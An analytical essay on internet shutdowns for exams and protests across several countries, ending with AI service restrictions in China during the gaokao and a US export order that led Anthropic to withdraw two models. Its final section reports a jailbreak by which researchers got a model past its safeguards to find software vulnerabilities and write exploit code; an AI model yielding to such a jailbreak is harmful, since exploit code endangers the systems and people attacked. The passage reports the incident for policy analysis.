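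### Whether the rulings worked

The Supreme Court does not appear to have decided whether a state may cut the internet to stop cheating. SFLC.in's 2022 petition asked it to set national guidelines and cancel Rajasthan's blanket order. In September 2022 the judges asked only the central government to respond, and only on whether it had a standard "protocol" for shutdowns, NDTV reported. In March 2023 they refused an urgent hearing on another petition, about Rajasthan's latest teacher recruitment exam, according to Press Trust of India's *Rajasthan* (2023).

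| Court event | Known exam shutdowns that followed |
| --- | --- |
| Rajasthan's promise, November 2018 | West Bengal in 2020; Arunachal Pradesh in 2020 and 2021; Rajasthan three times in 2021 |
| Calcutta stay, March 2022 | Assam twice in 2022; Rajasthan in 2023 and 2024; Assam and Jharkhand in September 2024 |
| Jharkhand order, September 2024 | None in India on Access Now's list for 2025 |

The first two clearly failed to end the practice. The Jharkhand order seems to have worked better, but one quiet year is weak evidence of that. Rajasthan had no known exam shutdown for three years after August 2018, then ordered three in about a month. The total number of shutdowns in India also fell in 2025. The Jharkhand order binds only one state, though it may have made officials elsewhere more cautious.

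The Internet Society ranks India among the main users of exam shutdowns, while Access Now lists none there for 2025. Both may be right, because the ranking draws on records going back to 2019, and India's place in it could be due to shutdowns up to September 2024.

### The Telegram block of June 2026

In 2026 exams were again the reason for a block, this time under a different law. After allegations of a leak, the authorities cancelled the May sitting of the NEET medical entrance exam and set a new one for 21 June, with about 2.2 million candidates. On 16 June the central government ordered a nationwide block on the messaging app Telegram until 22 June and told Telegram to disable message editing until the end of the month. *India blocked Telegram during exams* (Xynou and Filastò, 2026) reports measurements showing the block on several networks from 16 June. One Indian network also appears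 to have announced Telegram's routes as its own, and the false routes spread abroad and caused outages in several other countries.

The order used Section 69A of the Information Technology Act, which lets the central government block online "information" on grounds such as public order. Unlike the telecom law, this section does not first require a public emergency or a threat to public safety, which is the requirement that exam shutdowns most clearly fail. Under the section's rules, the order also told recipients to keep it confidential, whereas the telecom rules require officials to publish shutdown orders.

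Telegram sued, and on 19 June a single judge of the Delhi High Court upheld the block. The ruling, Karia (2026), in *Telegram FZ LLC & Anr. versus Union of India & Ors*, reproduces the government's case. Channels with names like "PAPER LEAKED NEET" were charging families for supposed exam papers. When Telegram removed a channel, its operators moved the subscribers to a backup. Fraudsters could also edit an old message afterwards to insert the real questions, so that the paper seemed to have leaked before the exam. Police in Ahmedabad had arrested members of a gang that ran eight channels and had moved about 15 million rupees through fraudulent accounts.

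Telegram replied that it had disabled 900 of the 1,300 links officials had sent it, and that the government could have kept targeting individual channels. It also said that millions of students and teachers used the app to share study material. At the hearing the judge seemed to share this concern. The Wire reported that he asked, "Can you block someone else's right to protect somebody else?" The next day he allowed the block, holding that "information" includes software and therefore a whole app, that removing channels one by one had failed, and that a block lasting less than a week was the least restrictive measure available.

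The evidence of fraud was much stronger than West Bengal's letter about a few students, and Telegram got a hearing before a government committee within a day. But the judge relied heavily on how short the block was, which does little to justify its breadth. Telegram has about 150 million users in India, nearly 70 for every candidate, which is an even worse ratio than in Algeria's 2018 exam shutdown. Singh (2026), in *From Post To Platform*, accepts that the Act's wording can cover a whole platform but objects that the judgment contains no limiting principle.

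A more basic objection is that exam fraud may not be a matter of public order. *India's Telegram Ban Cleared a Threshold Nobody Tested* (Gupta, 2026) cites Supreme Court rulings from the 1960s that separate "public order" from ordinary "law and order". To threaten public order, an act must disturb the life of the whole community, not just injure a particular group. Cheating candidates and their families out of money seems to injure only a particular group. Rajasthan's own exam orders had mentioned only law and order. Neither side argued the point in the Telegram case, so the judge did not decide it.

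Gupta is mostly right, but he slightly overstates his case when he writes that the government simply asserted a threat to public order. The government did claim that misuse of Telegram had already caused widespread unrest and that a repeat could lead to violence. This repeats the indirect argument for exam shutdowns, and the Jantar Mantar protest lends it some support. But those protesters were angry about a real leak, and blocking an app full of fake papers could do little about that.

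The block didn't address how other exam papers leak, either. On 27 June, police in Maharashtra intercepted a leaked paper for a teachers' exam and traced it to a printing press. Two days later, police in Jaipur broke up a cheating racket that had bribed invigilators. Gupta notes that neither scheme needed an app.

On 1 July the information technology ministry told Meta to postpone introducing usernames on WhatsApp. According to Gupta, the ministry reused arguments it had made against Telegram, including that usernames hide who people are. This time it sent a notice threatening unspecified "regulatory action" instead of issuing a blocking order that a court could review.

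## Why the accepted reasons widen, and what has reversed it

India's information technology ministry had no new emergency to cite when it reused its Telegram arguments against WhatsApp usernames, and it didn't need one. Several mechanisms make such a measure easier to repeat and extend, and most work even when every official is sincere. The evidence is much better for some mechanisms than for others.

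### What makes the next shutdown easier

Before a government's first shutdown, officials have to work out whom to call, which companies will comply, and which banks or airports must stay online. They can reuse that work the next time. Iraq moved within a year from a wartime shutdown to one for an exam, and later to shutdowns for whole exam seasons. Rosson and Anthonio report that in February 2025 Iraqi authorities cut off the internet service of Korek Telecom, a mobile operator, over alleged debts and regulatory violations. Thousands of people in the Kurdistan Region lost their connection, and the company called the move political.

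This sequence fits the idea that preparation makes later shutdowns easier, but preparation can't be the only cause. Uzbekistan was already cutting mobile service for exams in 2011, so a government doesn't need to practise on riots first. Kerala has had the same shutdown rules as every other Indian state since 2017 but had never used them by 2021, so a shutdown also requires someone who wants it.

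Loose wording in the law also helps officials widen their reasons. India's Home Ministry used the phrase "public safety" to cut mobile internet around a student protest in July 2026, though according to SFLC.in its orders described no actual danger. But officials in Iraq and Algeria widened their reasons at least as far while hardly mentioning a law. Loose wording probably matters most where officials expect to be asked for their legal basis, so it probably does the most damage in countries whose courts might otherwise stop them.

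The best-supported explanation is that the people who want a shutdown deal with few of the problems it causes. Within the Iraqi and Syrian governments, the objections seem to have come from the communications ministries, which have to handle complaints and compensation, rather than the education ministries, which benefit. If officials disagreed only about whether shutdowns work, there would be no reason for the objections to keep coming from the communications ministries.

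Russia has the same problem on a larger scale. Rosson and Anthonio describe an "uncoordinated web of authorities" ordering mobile shutdowns there as a defence against drones. The harms have included financial hardship and risks for children with diabetes, and no single office has to assess them together.

Junior officials also copy earlier orders. Bihar's order of March 2023 is a clear sign of this, because it blocked Google+ years after the service had closed. Copying keeps old reasons in use. It's less clear that it creates new ones, though an order written for a dangerous week can justify a shutdown in a calm one if nobody rewrites the reasons.

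Courts usually review shutdowns too late to stop them. Egypt's courts ruled on the 2011 blackout only after Mubarak had fallen. An official planning a three-hour exam shutdown has even less to fear, because service will be back before a judge has read the petition. The main exception so far is the Jharkhand High Court's requirement that officials get permission before a shutdown. Late review explains well why a bad reason stays in use, but not why anyone first thought of it.

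The last mechanism is that one government's shutdowns make the next government's look normal. The evidence for this is fairly good within a single country. Syria's new rulers kept Assad's exam shutdowns, in a milder form, for another season after overthrowing him. Across borders, the evidence is mostly that one country started after another. Mauritania started a year after Algeria, but both governments had exams to protect and may have reached the same idea separately. The Iraqi ministry that openly defended its exam shutdowns in 2016 is unlikely to have been encouraged by Uzbekistan's, which phone companies there falsely described as maintenance.

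### An illustration with numbers

A small model shows how these mechanisms could fit together. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. Suppose that an official orders a shutdown whenever

p × h × r > c

where p is the chance of harm without a shutdown, h is the size of that harm, r is the share of it that the shutdown would prevent, and c is the cost that the official personally bears. That cost might include the work of arranging the shutdown, angry colleagues, bad press and the risk of losing in court.

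| | Riot | School exam |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of harm (p) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Size of harm (h) | 1,000 | 20 |
| Share prevented (r) | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Expected benefit (p × h × r) | 150 | 7.2 |
| Decision when c = 100 | Shut down | Leave on |
| Decision when c = 5 | Shut down | Shut down |

The official would order a shutdown for the riot whether c is 100 or 5, but would order one for the exam only when c is 5. The exam is no more important than before and the official is no less honest, but a reason that used to be too weak is now good enough. So as shutdowns get easier to order, the additional ones will tend to have the weakest reasons.

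Most of the mechanisms lower c. Existing procedures save work, open-ended wording and late review reduce the legal risk, and a neighbour's example makes the decision less embarrassing. Besides lowering c, copying last year's order means reusing last year's guesses about p, h and r.

The cost to the public appears nowhere in the formula. Say that the exam shutdown costs everyone else 200. The official still orders it to prevent 7.2 worth of harm, and would do the same if the public's cost were 20,000. Now suppose that the official has to bear just 2 per cent of the 200, through compensation claims or complaints. Then c rises from 5 to 9 and the exam shutdown no longer goes ahead, while the riot shutdown passes as easily as before. (If the official had to count the full 200, even the riot shutdown would fail.)

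The model does not distinguish pretexts from sincere reasons, because h is whatever harm the official cares about. For a president facing a crowd, that may be the loss of the presidency. The model also assumes that the official has some idea of r. Without published evaluations, the official has to rely on their own beliefs about r, and an official who wants a shutdown has a motive to believe it is high.

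### Function creep and slippery slopes

Legal scholars call a closely related process function creep, which Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". Koops argues that a series of small steps can look like more of the same even when they add up to a different kind of thing, and that people should then debate the new thing on its merits.

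Algeria fits this rather well, even though a shutdown isn't a data-processing system. In four years its exam measures grew from a social media block to a national shutdown lasting most of the day. Each step could pass for a stricter version of the one before. But a shutdown that stops a country from working is a different policy from a block that stops candidates from sharing papers on Facebook, and nobody seems to have debated the shutdown separately.

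"Imperceptibly" fits less well, because Iraq announces its exam shutdowns in advance and everyone affected can see when their phones stop working. But people may have missed how far the justification had moved, since each year's announcement only had to resemble the previous year's.

An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research group, objects that definitions like Koops's make creep sound like an exception. It argues that the ability to take on new functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems, so people should expect repurposing from the start. This is even more true of shutdowns. The few lines of router configuration that disconnected Egypt during an uprising could also disconnect it for a school exam. Nothing in the technology ties a shutdown to a particular reason, so any limit has to come from law, politics or money.

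Slippery-slope arguments have a poor reputation because accepting one measure doesn't logically commit anyone to the next. Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, instead asks how decision A can make decision B more likely in practice. In *Slippery Slope June*, a later serialisation on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, he stresses that this can happen in many ways, many of which have little to do with analogy or changes in moral attitudes.

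One of them is cost. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Being Alert to the Slippery Slope Risk* advises legislators and voters to ask how a proposed measure would change the cost of later ones. This is the falling c in the model. Someone who supports a shutdown power for riots but opposes it for exams can therefore reasonably vote against creating it, because creating it for riots would lower the cost of extending it to exams.

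Accepted reasons can also widen through changes in people's attitudes. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, people tend to assume that the reasons behind an existing rule are probably sound, and they may then accept other proposals that rest on the same reasons. The effect depends on what people think those reasons are. If Iraqis saw the 2014 shutdown as a way to stop harmful messages, they might also accept exam shutdowns, since a leaked exam paper is a harmful message too. The 2014 shutdown would do little to prepare them for exam shutdowns if they saw it as a measure against an army that had seized whole provinces.

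There is hardly any evidence of what people actually believed. Ministries, compensation bills and a refused request support the cost explanation, so on present evidence it accounts for more.

Volokh also describes slippery slopes that arise because a careful rule is hard to administer. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes* gives the example of the US Supreme Court, which once came within one vote of abolishing the obscenity exception to free speech protection, partly because the test for obscenity was so hard to apply. India's necessity test is just as demanding. To apply it properly, an official needs to know which messages are spreading, on which services, and what else the police have tried. The test remained law, but officials stopped doing this work. It takes much less time to write that there is an "apprehension" about "anti-social elements", and a review committee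 that receives such an order has no facts to check.

### Whether emergency powers only ever grow

According to the ratchet theory, a more pessimistic claim about emergencies in general, each crisis takes away some protection and only part of it is restored afterwards, so executive power grows from one crisis to the next.

In *Accommodating Emergencies*, Posner and Vermeule (2003) defend the view that constitutional rules should relax in an emergency. One objection they address is the ratchet, the idea that rules relaxed in a crisis stay relaxed afterwards. They ask what would prevent a legislature or court from taking back the power it gave up, and whether the result would even be bad. They also raise the possibility of a "libertarian ratchet", in which protections build up instead.

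In a later reply to the legal scholar Mark Tushnet, Posner and Vermeule add that a lasting change may reflect new information. People learned from the attacks of 11 September 2001 that better security could save thousands of lives rather than hundreds, so those who then accepted more security may only have revised their estimate of its benefits.

Algeria's government could say the same. It learned from the 2016 leak that a few phones can ruin an exam for half a million people, and responding to that is hardly sinister. But a government learning from experience would presumably want to know whether its new measure works, and Algeria seems to have kept extending its measures without publishing any evaluation.

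Iraq's shutdowns have become shorter and India's rarer, so the strict version of the ratchet theory, in which powers only grow, is wrong about shutdowns. But neither government has given up the reasons it used before. The reasons themselves seem to work somewhat like a ratchet, which matters because a government that has only used a reason less often can start using it more again without having to defend it anew.

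Vermeule (2008) points out that growth in executive power is a problem only if the executive gets more than rational legislators would provide, since a sensible legislature would also grant more power after an attack. India offers a rare chance to check this. Its parliamentary committee concluded that officials were misusing the shutdown rules, and so using more power than informed legislators thought they had. But two years later Parliament passed a new telecommunications law that left the legal test for shutdowns nearly unchanged. The members who had studied shutdowns wanted officials to have less power, and the full Parliament either disagreed or didn't think about it much.

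Posner and Vermeule argue for deferring to governments in emergencies. Even if we accept that argument in full, it doesn't justify exam shutdowns, because an exam the state has scheduled isn't an emergency.

### Four judgments in West Africa

On 14 May 2025 the Court of Justice of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) ruled that Senegal had violated freedom of expression, access to information and the right to work by cutting internet service and social media in June and July 2023. An association of technology users and its president, the IT consultant Ndiaga Gueye, had brought the case. Internet Society's *ECOWAS Court Finds Senegal in Violation of Freedom of Expression* (2025) reproduces the court's announcement of the ruling.

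Senegal had argued that it needed the shutdowns to protect public order and national security by stopping "subversive messages". The judges answered that such measures need a clear basis in law and must be necessary and proportionate, The Gambia Journal reported. They ordered Senegal not to impose unlawful or arbitrary shutdowns.

The judgment is a real legal gain. Olatayo, in *A Review of L'Association des Utilisateurs des Technologies de l'Information*, reads it as treating a connection as a condition for enjoying civil, political and economic rights, not just a technical convenience. The finding on the right to work is especially useful, because lost income is a large part of what a shutdown costs the public and governments rarely have to account for it. But the judges put the damage to Gueye's right to work at 250,000 CFA francs, or about 380 euros, which is too little to deter a government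 from a shutdown.

Access Now's *Resilience and resistance* (2026) lists 15 African countries with shutdowns in 2025, and Senegal is not among them. It would be wrong to credit the court with this, because the list covers the whole year, including the months before the judgment, and Senegal's government had already changed. The protests of June 2023 were in support of the opposition leader Ousmane Sonko. The old government cut the internet again in early February 2024, after the presidential election was postponed, according to Internet Society's *CPJ welcomes West African lawsuit against Senegal internet shutdowns*. By April 2024 Sonko was prime minister.

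The court's earlier judgments are a better test because more time has passed since they were issued. The Senegal case was the fourth shutdown case to come before the court since 2020.

| Country | What the court ruled unlawful | Shutdowns in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Togo | Shutdowns during protests in 2017 | 1 |
| Guinea | Shutdowns and platform blocks in March and October 2020 | 2 |
| Nigeria | Seven-month Twitter block from June 2021 | 2 |
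| Senegal | Shutdowns and platform blocks in June and July 2023 | 0 |

Togo had the worst of these results. In 2020 the court ruled its 2017 shutdowns illegal and, as Toussi notes, ordered it to pay a fine. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *ECOWAS Court upholds digital rights, rules 2017 internet shutdowns in Togo illegal* quotes an Access Now lawyer who said Togo's government now had to meet its human rights commitments online as well as offline. During new protests in the summer of 2025, the authorities slowed the internet until it was unusable from 9 a.m. to midnight every day for more than two months, Rosson and Anthonio report. The authorities also blocked Facebook, Signal, Telegram and YouTube, some for as long as three months. The table counts all of this as one shutdown.

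Guinea did not defend itself in the case over its shutdowns before a referendum and a presidential election. Media Defence's *ECOWAS Court condemns internet shutdown in Guinea* describes a judgment in default, which a court gives when the defendant fails to respond. Guinea had another election shutdown in 2025.

Nigeria's case is more encouraging. The government had blocked Twitter after the company deleted a tweet by President Muhammadu Buhari that some people read as a threat of genocide. In 2022 the court told Nigeria to make sure that such a block didn't happen again, according to EFF (2022), a US digital rights group. At least one of Nigeria's two shutdowns in 2025 was part of an armed conflict rather than a dispute with a social media company. The judgment may have discouraged blocks like the one on Twitter, but social media companies rarely delete a president's posts, so there have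 been few chances to test this.

All four judgments came after service had returned, and the Senegalese one took nearly two years. The court also depends on governments to carry out its decisions. It has established that shutdowns of this kind are unlawful, but its rulings have barely changed what a government risks by ordering one.

### Kenya's court order and the next exam season

Kenya's High Court acted on the same day as the ECOWAS court, and its approach was more promising because it tried to stop future shutdowns. Seven organisations had challenged four disruptions, including slow internet during the 2024 protests and the Telegram blocks during the 2023 and 2024 school-leaving exams. Justice Bahati Mwamuye issued a conservatory order, which preserves the existing situation until the court decides the case. It covers the Communications Authority, the responsible minister, the attorney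 general and the phone companies Safaricom and Airtel.

Maina, in *Kenyan High Court Halts Internet Shutdowns Amid Civil Liberties Lawsuit*, quotes the order as forbidding "unlawfully" causing "any wholesale shutdown, blockage, denial of access or service". The words "unlawfully" and "wholesale" both limit the order. A government that believes its next block is lawful can claim that the order doesn't apply, and a block on one app is arguably not "wholesale". Other reports describe a broader order. Walter (2025), in *Court blocks government, mobile operators from shutting down internet*, says it covers social media platforms, and Kiprono understood it to mean that the regulator needs court approval before disrupting access during protests or emergencies.

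The order didn't prevent Kenya from blocking Telegram during the national exams later that year, for the third time running. The petitioners had complained about this practice, and the order was supposed to hold until the end of the case. The block may or may not have violated the order's exact terms.

The 2024 block shows how routine the practice had become. The Communications Authority had written to the phone companies asking them to block Telegram on weekdays from 7 to 10 a.m. and from 1 to 4 p.m., until 22 November. *Kenya blocked Telegram during the KCSE 2024 exams* (Yachmeneva, 2025) reports measurements showing that some networks were still blocking it until 29 November, a week after the end date. The petitioners put the national loss at $6.3 million a day, which seems high for a block on one app. Whatever the true amount was, neither the regulator nor the exam authorities had to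 pay it, so they had no strong reason to make sure the block ended on time.

The case may achieve more through evidence than through the order. Mwananchi reported that the judge told the government and the companies to preserve every document, instruction and letter about the earlier disruptions. OONI, a nonprofit that measures internet censorship, has also supplied data to the court. If the case reaches a full judgment, the judges should be able to see who asked for each block and why, which India's parliamentary committee never could. The petitioners were still waiting in March 2026, and they fear another shutdown at the 2027 general election.

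### Bangladesh's ban

Bangladesh has approved the strongest formal ban on shutdowns. In July 2024 Sheikh Hasina's government cut the internet during the student protests that soon drove her from office. On 24 December 2025 the interim government that followed approved a telecommunications ordinance whose Section 97 permanently prohibits internet shutdowns "under any circumstances", according to the state news agency BSS (2025).

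The interim administration's reform survived the change to an elected parliament, although governments often drop such reforms. Parliament passed the telecommunications bill by voice vote on 9 April 2026 without amending any clause (DigiBanglaTech's *Telecom Amendment Bill 2026 Passed by Voice Vote* (2026)). Faiz Ahmad Taiyeb, a former special assistant to the interim leader, said afterwards that the law prohibits shutdowns (DigiBanglaTech's *Cyber Security Statute Strengthened* (2026)). This is perhaps the strongest recent candidate for Posner and Vermeule's label of a libertarian ratchet, because an abuse in a crisis led to a protection that the next government kept.

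An outright ban also prevents widening, because it leaves no statutory grounds for officials to interpret more broadly. In India, by contrast, courts and officials can argue for years over what "public safety" covers. Under a ban, police facing a real riot cannot lawfully cut the internet even for an hour, but that is a minor drawback to anyone who doubts that shutdowns calm riots.

The Daily Star's *The draft Telecommunication Ordinance 2025* explains that Bangladesh never had an explicit legal basis for its earlier shutdowns. The national monitoring centre gave phone companies orders orally or in encrypted messages, and nobody published or reviewed them. A government that shut down the internet without legal authority could do so again despite a ban. The ban does give companies something to cite when they refuse an order and victims a clear rule to sue under, but companies and victims will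 need courage or an independent court to use it.

The rest of the reform makes this worry more serious. In its *GNI Statement on Digital Policy Reforms in Bangladesh*, the Global Network Initiative, a group of companies, academics and rights organisations, called the ban the only discernible positive development in the ordinance. The government had allowed ten days for consultation, then revised the draft without consulting again. It had reportedly dropped plans to dissolve the monitoring centre and its surveillance system, and it created a new body with broad surveillance powers, overseen by a council that the home secretary chairs. Parliament then removed many of the remaining safeguards on surveillance, according to eight human rights groups cited in CADE's *Human rights groups urge Bangladesh to reform surveillance laws*. So the officials who used to send the shutdown orders have lost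 that power but kept most of their others.

Bangladesh had no shutdown on Access Now's list for 2025, so the practice had stopped before the ban existed. As in Senegal, the people who had been subjected to a shutdown had won, and that probably did more to end the practice than any legal text. Businesses also had reason to support the ban. The Financial Express recalled heavy losses from past blackouts and called the ban a long-awaited guarantee for freelancers, online shops and payment companies. The main test of the ban will come when a government whose leaders no longer remember the events of 2024 faces a large protest.

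The government may not need to break the ban when that happens. In November 2026, Amnesty International USA's *Bangladesh* warned that proposed changes to the online speech laws would give the authorities wide and arbitrary powers to police content. On 26 November, a group of organisations asked the government to restore the safeguards it had "stripped away" (Access Now's *Supporting a progressive digital reform agenda for Bangladesh*). India had already avoided its own emergency test by using an online content law to block Telegram.

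## AI services already switched off: China's entrance exams and the US order of June 2026

Most people use large AI models over the internet, and the models run on servers that their developers own or rent. A developer can therefore turn off one feature, or a whole model, for everyone at once without involving a telecom company. China's leading chatbots already stop answering exam questions during the national university entrance exam. In June 2026, a letter from the US Commerce Department led one company to withdraw two models from all users within hours.

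### What Chinese chatbots refuse to do on exam days

China's university entrance exam, the gaokao, takes place every June and is often the only result that universities consider. About 13.4 million students sat it in 2025, according to *Alibaba, Tencent freeze AI tools during high-stakes China exam* (Ding, 2025). A candidate could cheat by sending a photo of a question to a chatbot and getting an answer within seconds. During exam hours that year, Tencent's Yuanbao and Moonshot's Kimi suspended photo recognition. Alibaba's Qwen still read other pictures, but when Ding's team sent it a test paper, they received a message that the service was frozen during exam hours from 7 to 10 June.

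Some companies restricted more than others. City News Service's *AI Platforms to Restrict Exam Assistance Features During Gaokao* (2026) reports that ByteDance's Doubao identified landscape photos but rejected exam questions, while Kimi refused every image.

In 2026 the suspended features also included writing essays and analysing exam questions, according to *高考AI“限时静音”背后* (申, 2026), a commentary on a state news portal. Online homework tools for schoolchildren were due to restrict their answers too, but the chatbots would still answer everyday questions (*AI Also Pauses*, Asia Business Daily, 2026).

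In *高考期间禁用AI拍题答疑？* (伍 and 霍, 2026), two journalists describe testing this outside an exam centre in Shenzhen on 7 June, the first morning of the exam. At 8.30 a.m. they sent Doubao a page from a mock paper. On an iPhone, it replied that the feature was closed to keep the exam fair and would reopen after each paper, while on a Huawei phone the upload failed. Once the exam had begun, Yuanbao, Qwen and DeepSeek refused the same page. Since the page came from a mock paper, the filters evidently also block people who are revising honestly.

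China had restricted a similar tool before chatbots became popular. Lee (2021) reported in December that regulators had suspended homework apps that find answers from a photo. The feature had become controversial that June, when a student in Hubei province used one of the apps to look for answers during the entrance exam.

### Whether the state ordered it

No published order has come to light, and the companies gave different accounts. In late May 2026 a Chinese newspaper asked several of them what they planned to do. Doubao's customer service said that it would stop solving questions from photos, but that official notices, which could mean notices from the government or from ByteDance itself, had not yet arrived. Baidu said it had received no directive. A representative of iFlytek, another AI company, had no concrete instructions either but expected some limits on all the major models.

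Three days later, state television announced that the main platforms would apply "special controls" during the exam. Asia Business Daily reported that the education and public security ministries and the internet regulator had met earlier in the spring to discuss exam security and had promised to crack down on high-tech cheating. The police also said they would guard against the use of AI models to help candidates, according to 广东交通之声's *高考期间，公安机关将全力防范AI大模型被用于助考等违法犯罪行为* (2026).

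Commentators in state media disagreed about how to describe the limits. The portal commentary called them technical "self-discipline", and *科技向善，高考期间AI被“上锁”，技术首先要守护公平！* (张, 林 and 张, 2026), a radio commentary, called them an industry consensus. But *当高考遇见AI* (申, 2026), which gives the view of a researcher at an institute under the state planning agency, says that the platforms carried out "control requirements", and also describes the limits as an agreement between education authorities, platforms and society.

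The state probably made its wishes known informally and the companies complied. Competing companies are unlikely to disable the same popular feature during the same hours, with similar messages about fairness, without some coordination. But they may have acted partly on their own, since no company wants its chatbot at the centre of a national cheating scandal.

An AI shutdown order is a government order to stop, suspend, slow or withdraw an AI system. If there was no order, China's limits do not strictly qualify. Informal limits are in one way worse for the public than an order, because there is no document to challenge and no statutory trigger that a judge could check, much as with Iraq's exam shutdowns.

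### Compared with a national internet cut

The four questions used earlier for comparing shutdowns also work for a chatbot.

| | National internet cut (Algeria, 2018) | AI feature limits (China, 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gravity | Low: unfair marks, perhaps a resit | Similar, though one exam largely decides university entry |
| Imminence | High: the exam has a fixed date | High: the exam has a fixed date |
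| Dependence on the service | Strong for leaked papers, weaker for other cheating | Strong for getting AI answers to photographed questions, weak for leaks and human helpers |
| Uninvolved people | Most internet users lose everything online, for hours at a time | Users of the main chatbots lose a few features, for hours at a time |

The main difference is in the last row. During the exam, a Chinese shopkeeper can still take payments and a patient can still call an ambulance through an app, while a student in another school year may have to wait until the afternoon for homework help. Limiting AI services is a much better way to protect an exam than shutting down the internet.

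The benefit of the limits is harder to judge. Candidates may not bring a phone into the exam room, even one that is switched off, so the limits matter only when someone has got one past the security checks. Xie Yongjiang, a law professor in Beijing, defends the limits by arguing that AI could "magnify" even the smallest loophole in the exam's organisation (Shan, in *AI can assist preparation for taking 'gaokao' exams* (2026)). But a cheat who can send out a photo can also send it to a person, or to a model downloaded onto a private computer, where no company can turn off a feature. As with internet shutdowns for exams, nobody seems to have published evidence of how much cheating the limits prevent.

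Measures that take so little to impose are also easy to extend. A week after the 2026 exam, the planning-agency researcher suggested using the same approach in other high-risk settings that affect social fairness and the public interest. Almost any government policy affects the public interest. The limits on Chinese chatbots began with exams, so a later restriction during a protest would have a much graver reason than the first.

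### The letter of 12 June

The US case began with a claim about national security. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, released two versions of its most capable model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was limited to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

The government had just set out a voluntary approach to such releases. Krikorian, chief technology officer of Firefox maker Mozilla, writes in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that an executive order of 2 June created a framework for developers and officials to work together on new models before launch, and disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

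At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026)). Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the next day that the department had sent the letter.

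Formally, the letter only required Anthropic to get a licence before foreigners used the models. But Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) that the letter took effect at once and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. Its other models stayed online. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) described the practical effect as a global kill switch.

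The department may not have intended a shutdown, but an order that a company can obey only by shutting down completely is a shutdown order in practice. Officials could have asked Anthropic beforehand whether it could tell foreigners from Americans.

### An "is informed" letter and its legal basis

US export rules mostly work through published lists of controlled items and restricted buyers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can bypass these lists with an "is informed" letter, which tells one company, privately and in writing, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule would normally need. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the department had fairly regularly sent such letters to chip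 exporters about specific customers in China, and public restrictions often followed.

The letter to Anthropic, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, cited two provisions. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), lets the government set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The second, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, lets the bureau require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

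Lawyers quickly saw that the second provision didn't match the order. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the rule concerns a defined set of countries, while the letter covered foreign nationals from every country. Under the letter, a paralegal in Canada needed a licence just as a Russian intelligence officer did. The paper also notes that the letter didn't say which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

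A more basic doubt is whether using a model counts as an export. The rules treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. This plainly covers an engineer who hands over secret designs. It probably also covers handing over a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run a copy. But someone who types a question into Fable receives only an answer, not the weights.

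The bureau's past positions support the critics. In 2016 it said that potential access to technology is not a release. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) lists three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau said that using cloud software remotely is not an export unless technology or source code is transferred. Rozenshtein notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access because the existing rules had not traditionally covered it.

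Rozenshtein called the government's authority plausible, because the rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items. If equipment for cyberattacks is a controlled item, a model's answers that help someone build it might count as technology. But the Harvard Law Review essay replies that the letter required a licence for the models themselves and didn't mention particular answers.

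Commerce could also argue that access gradually gives the technology away through distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. The essay answers that people can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the rules don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The critics' argument is stronger, although the question was new and no judge had ruled on it.

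On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order cancelled, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's statutory authority. The government lifted the controls a week later. As with the central Delhi shutdown, no ruling seems to have followed.

### What the government feared

The concern was a jailbreak, a way of bypassing a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company had refused. Rozenshtein quotes him as saying the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

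Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. It later reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration. The company argued that new releases would essentially stop if the government applied the same standard to every developer.

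These results come from a company defending its product, but they are specific enough for others to check. The government published no technical findings. Krikorian adds that the government told its AI testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to stop publishing while the order was carried out. Anthropic says that researchers from the center tested both the company's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

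More than 80 security leaders called the shutdown reckless, arguing that comparable abilities existed elsewhere and that defenders had lost useful tools. This raises the yardstick's question about dependence, since removing one model prevents little if an attacker can turn to another. Krikorian cites tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which GPT-5.5 completed a simulated cyberattack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, in three.

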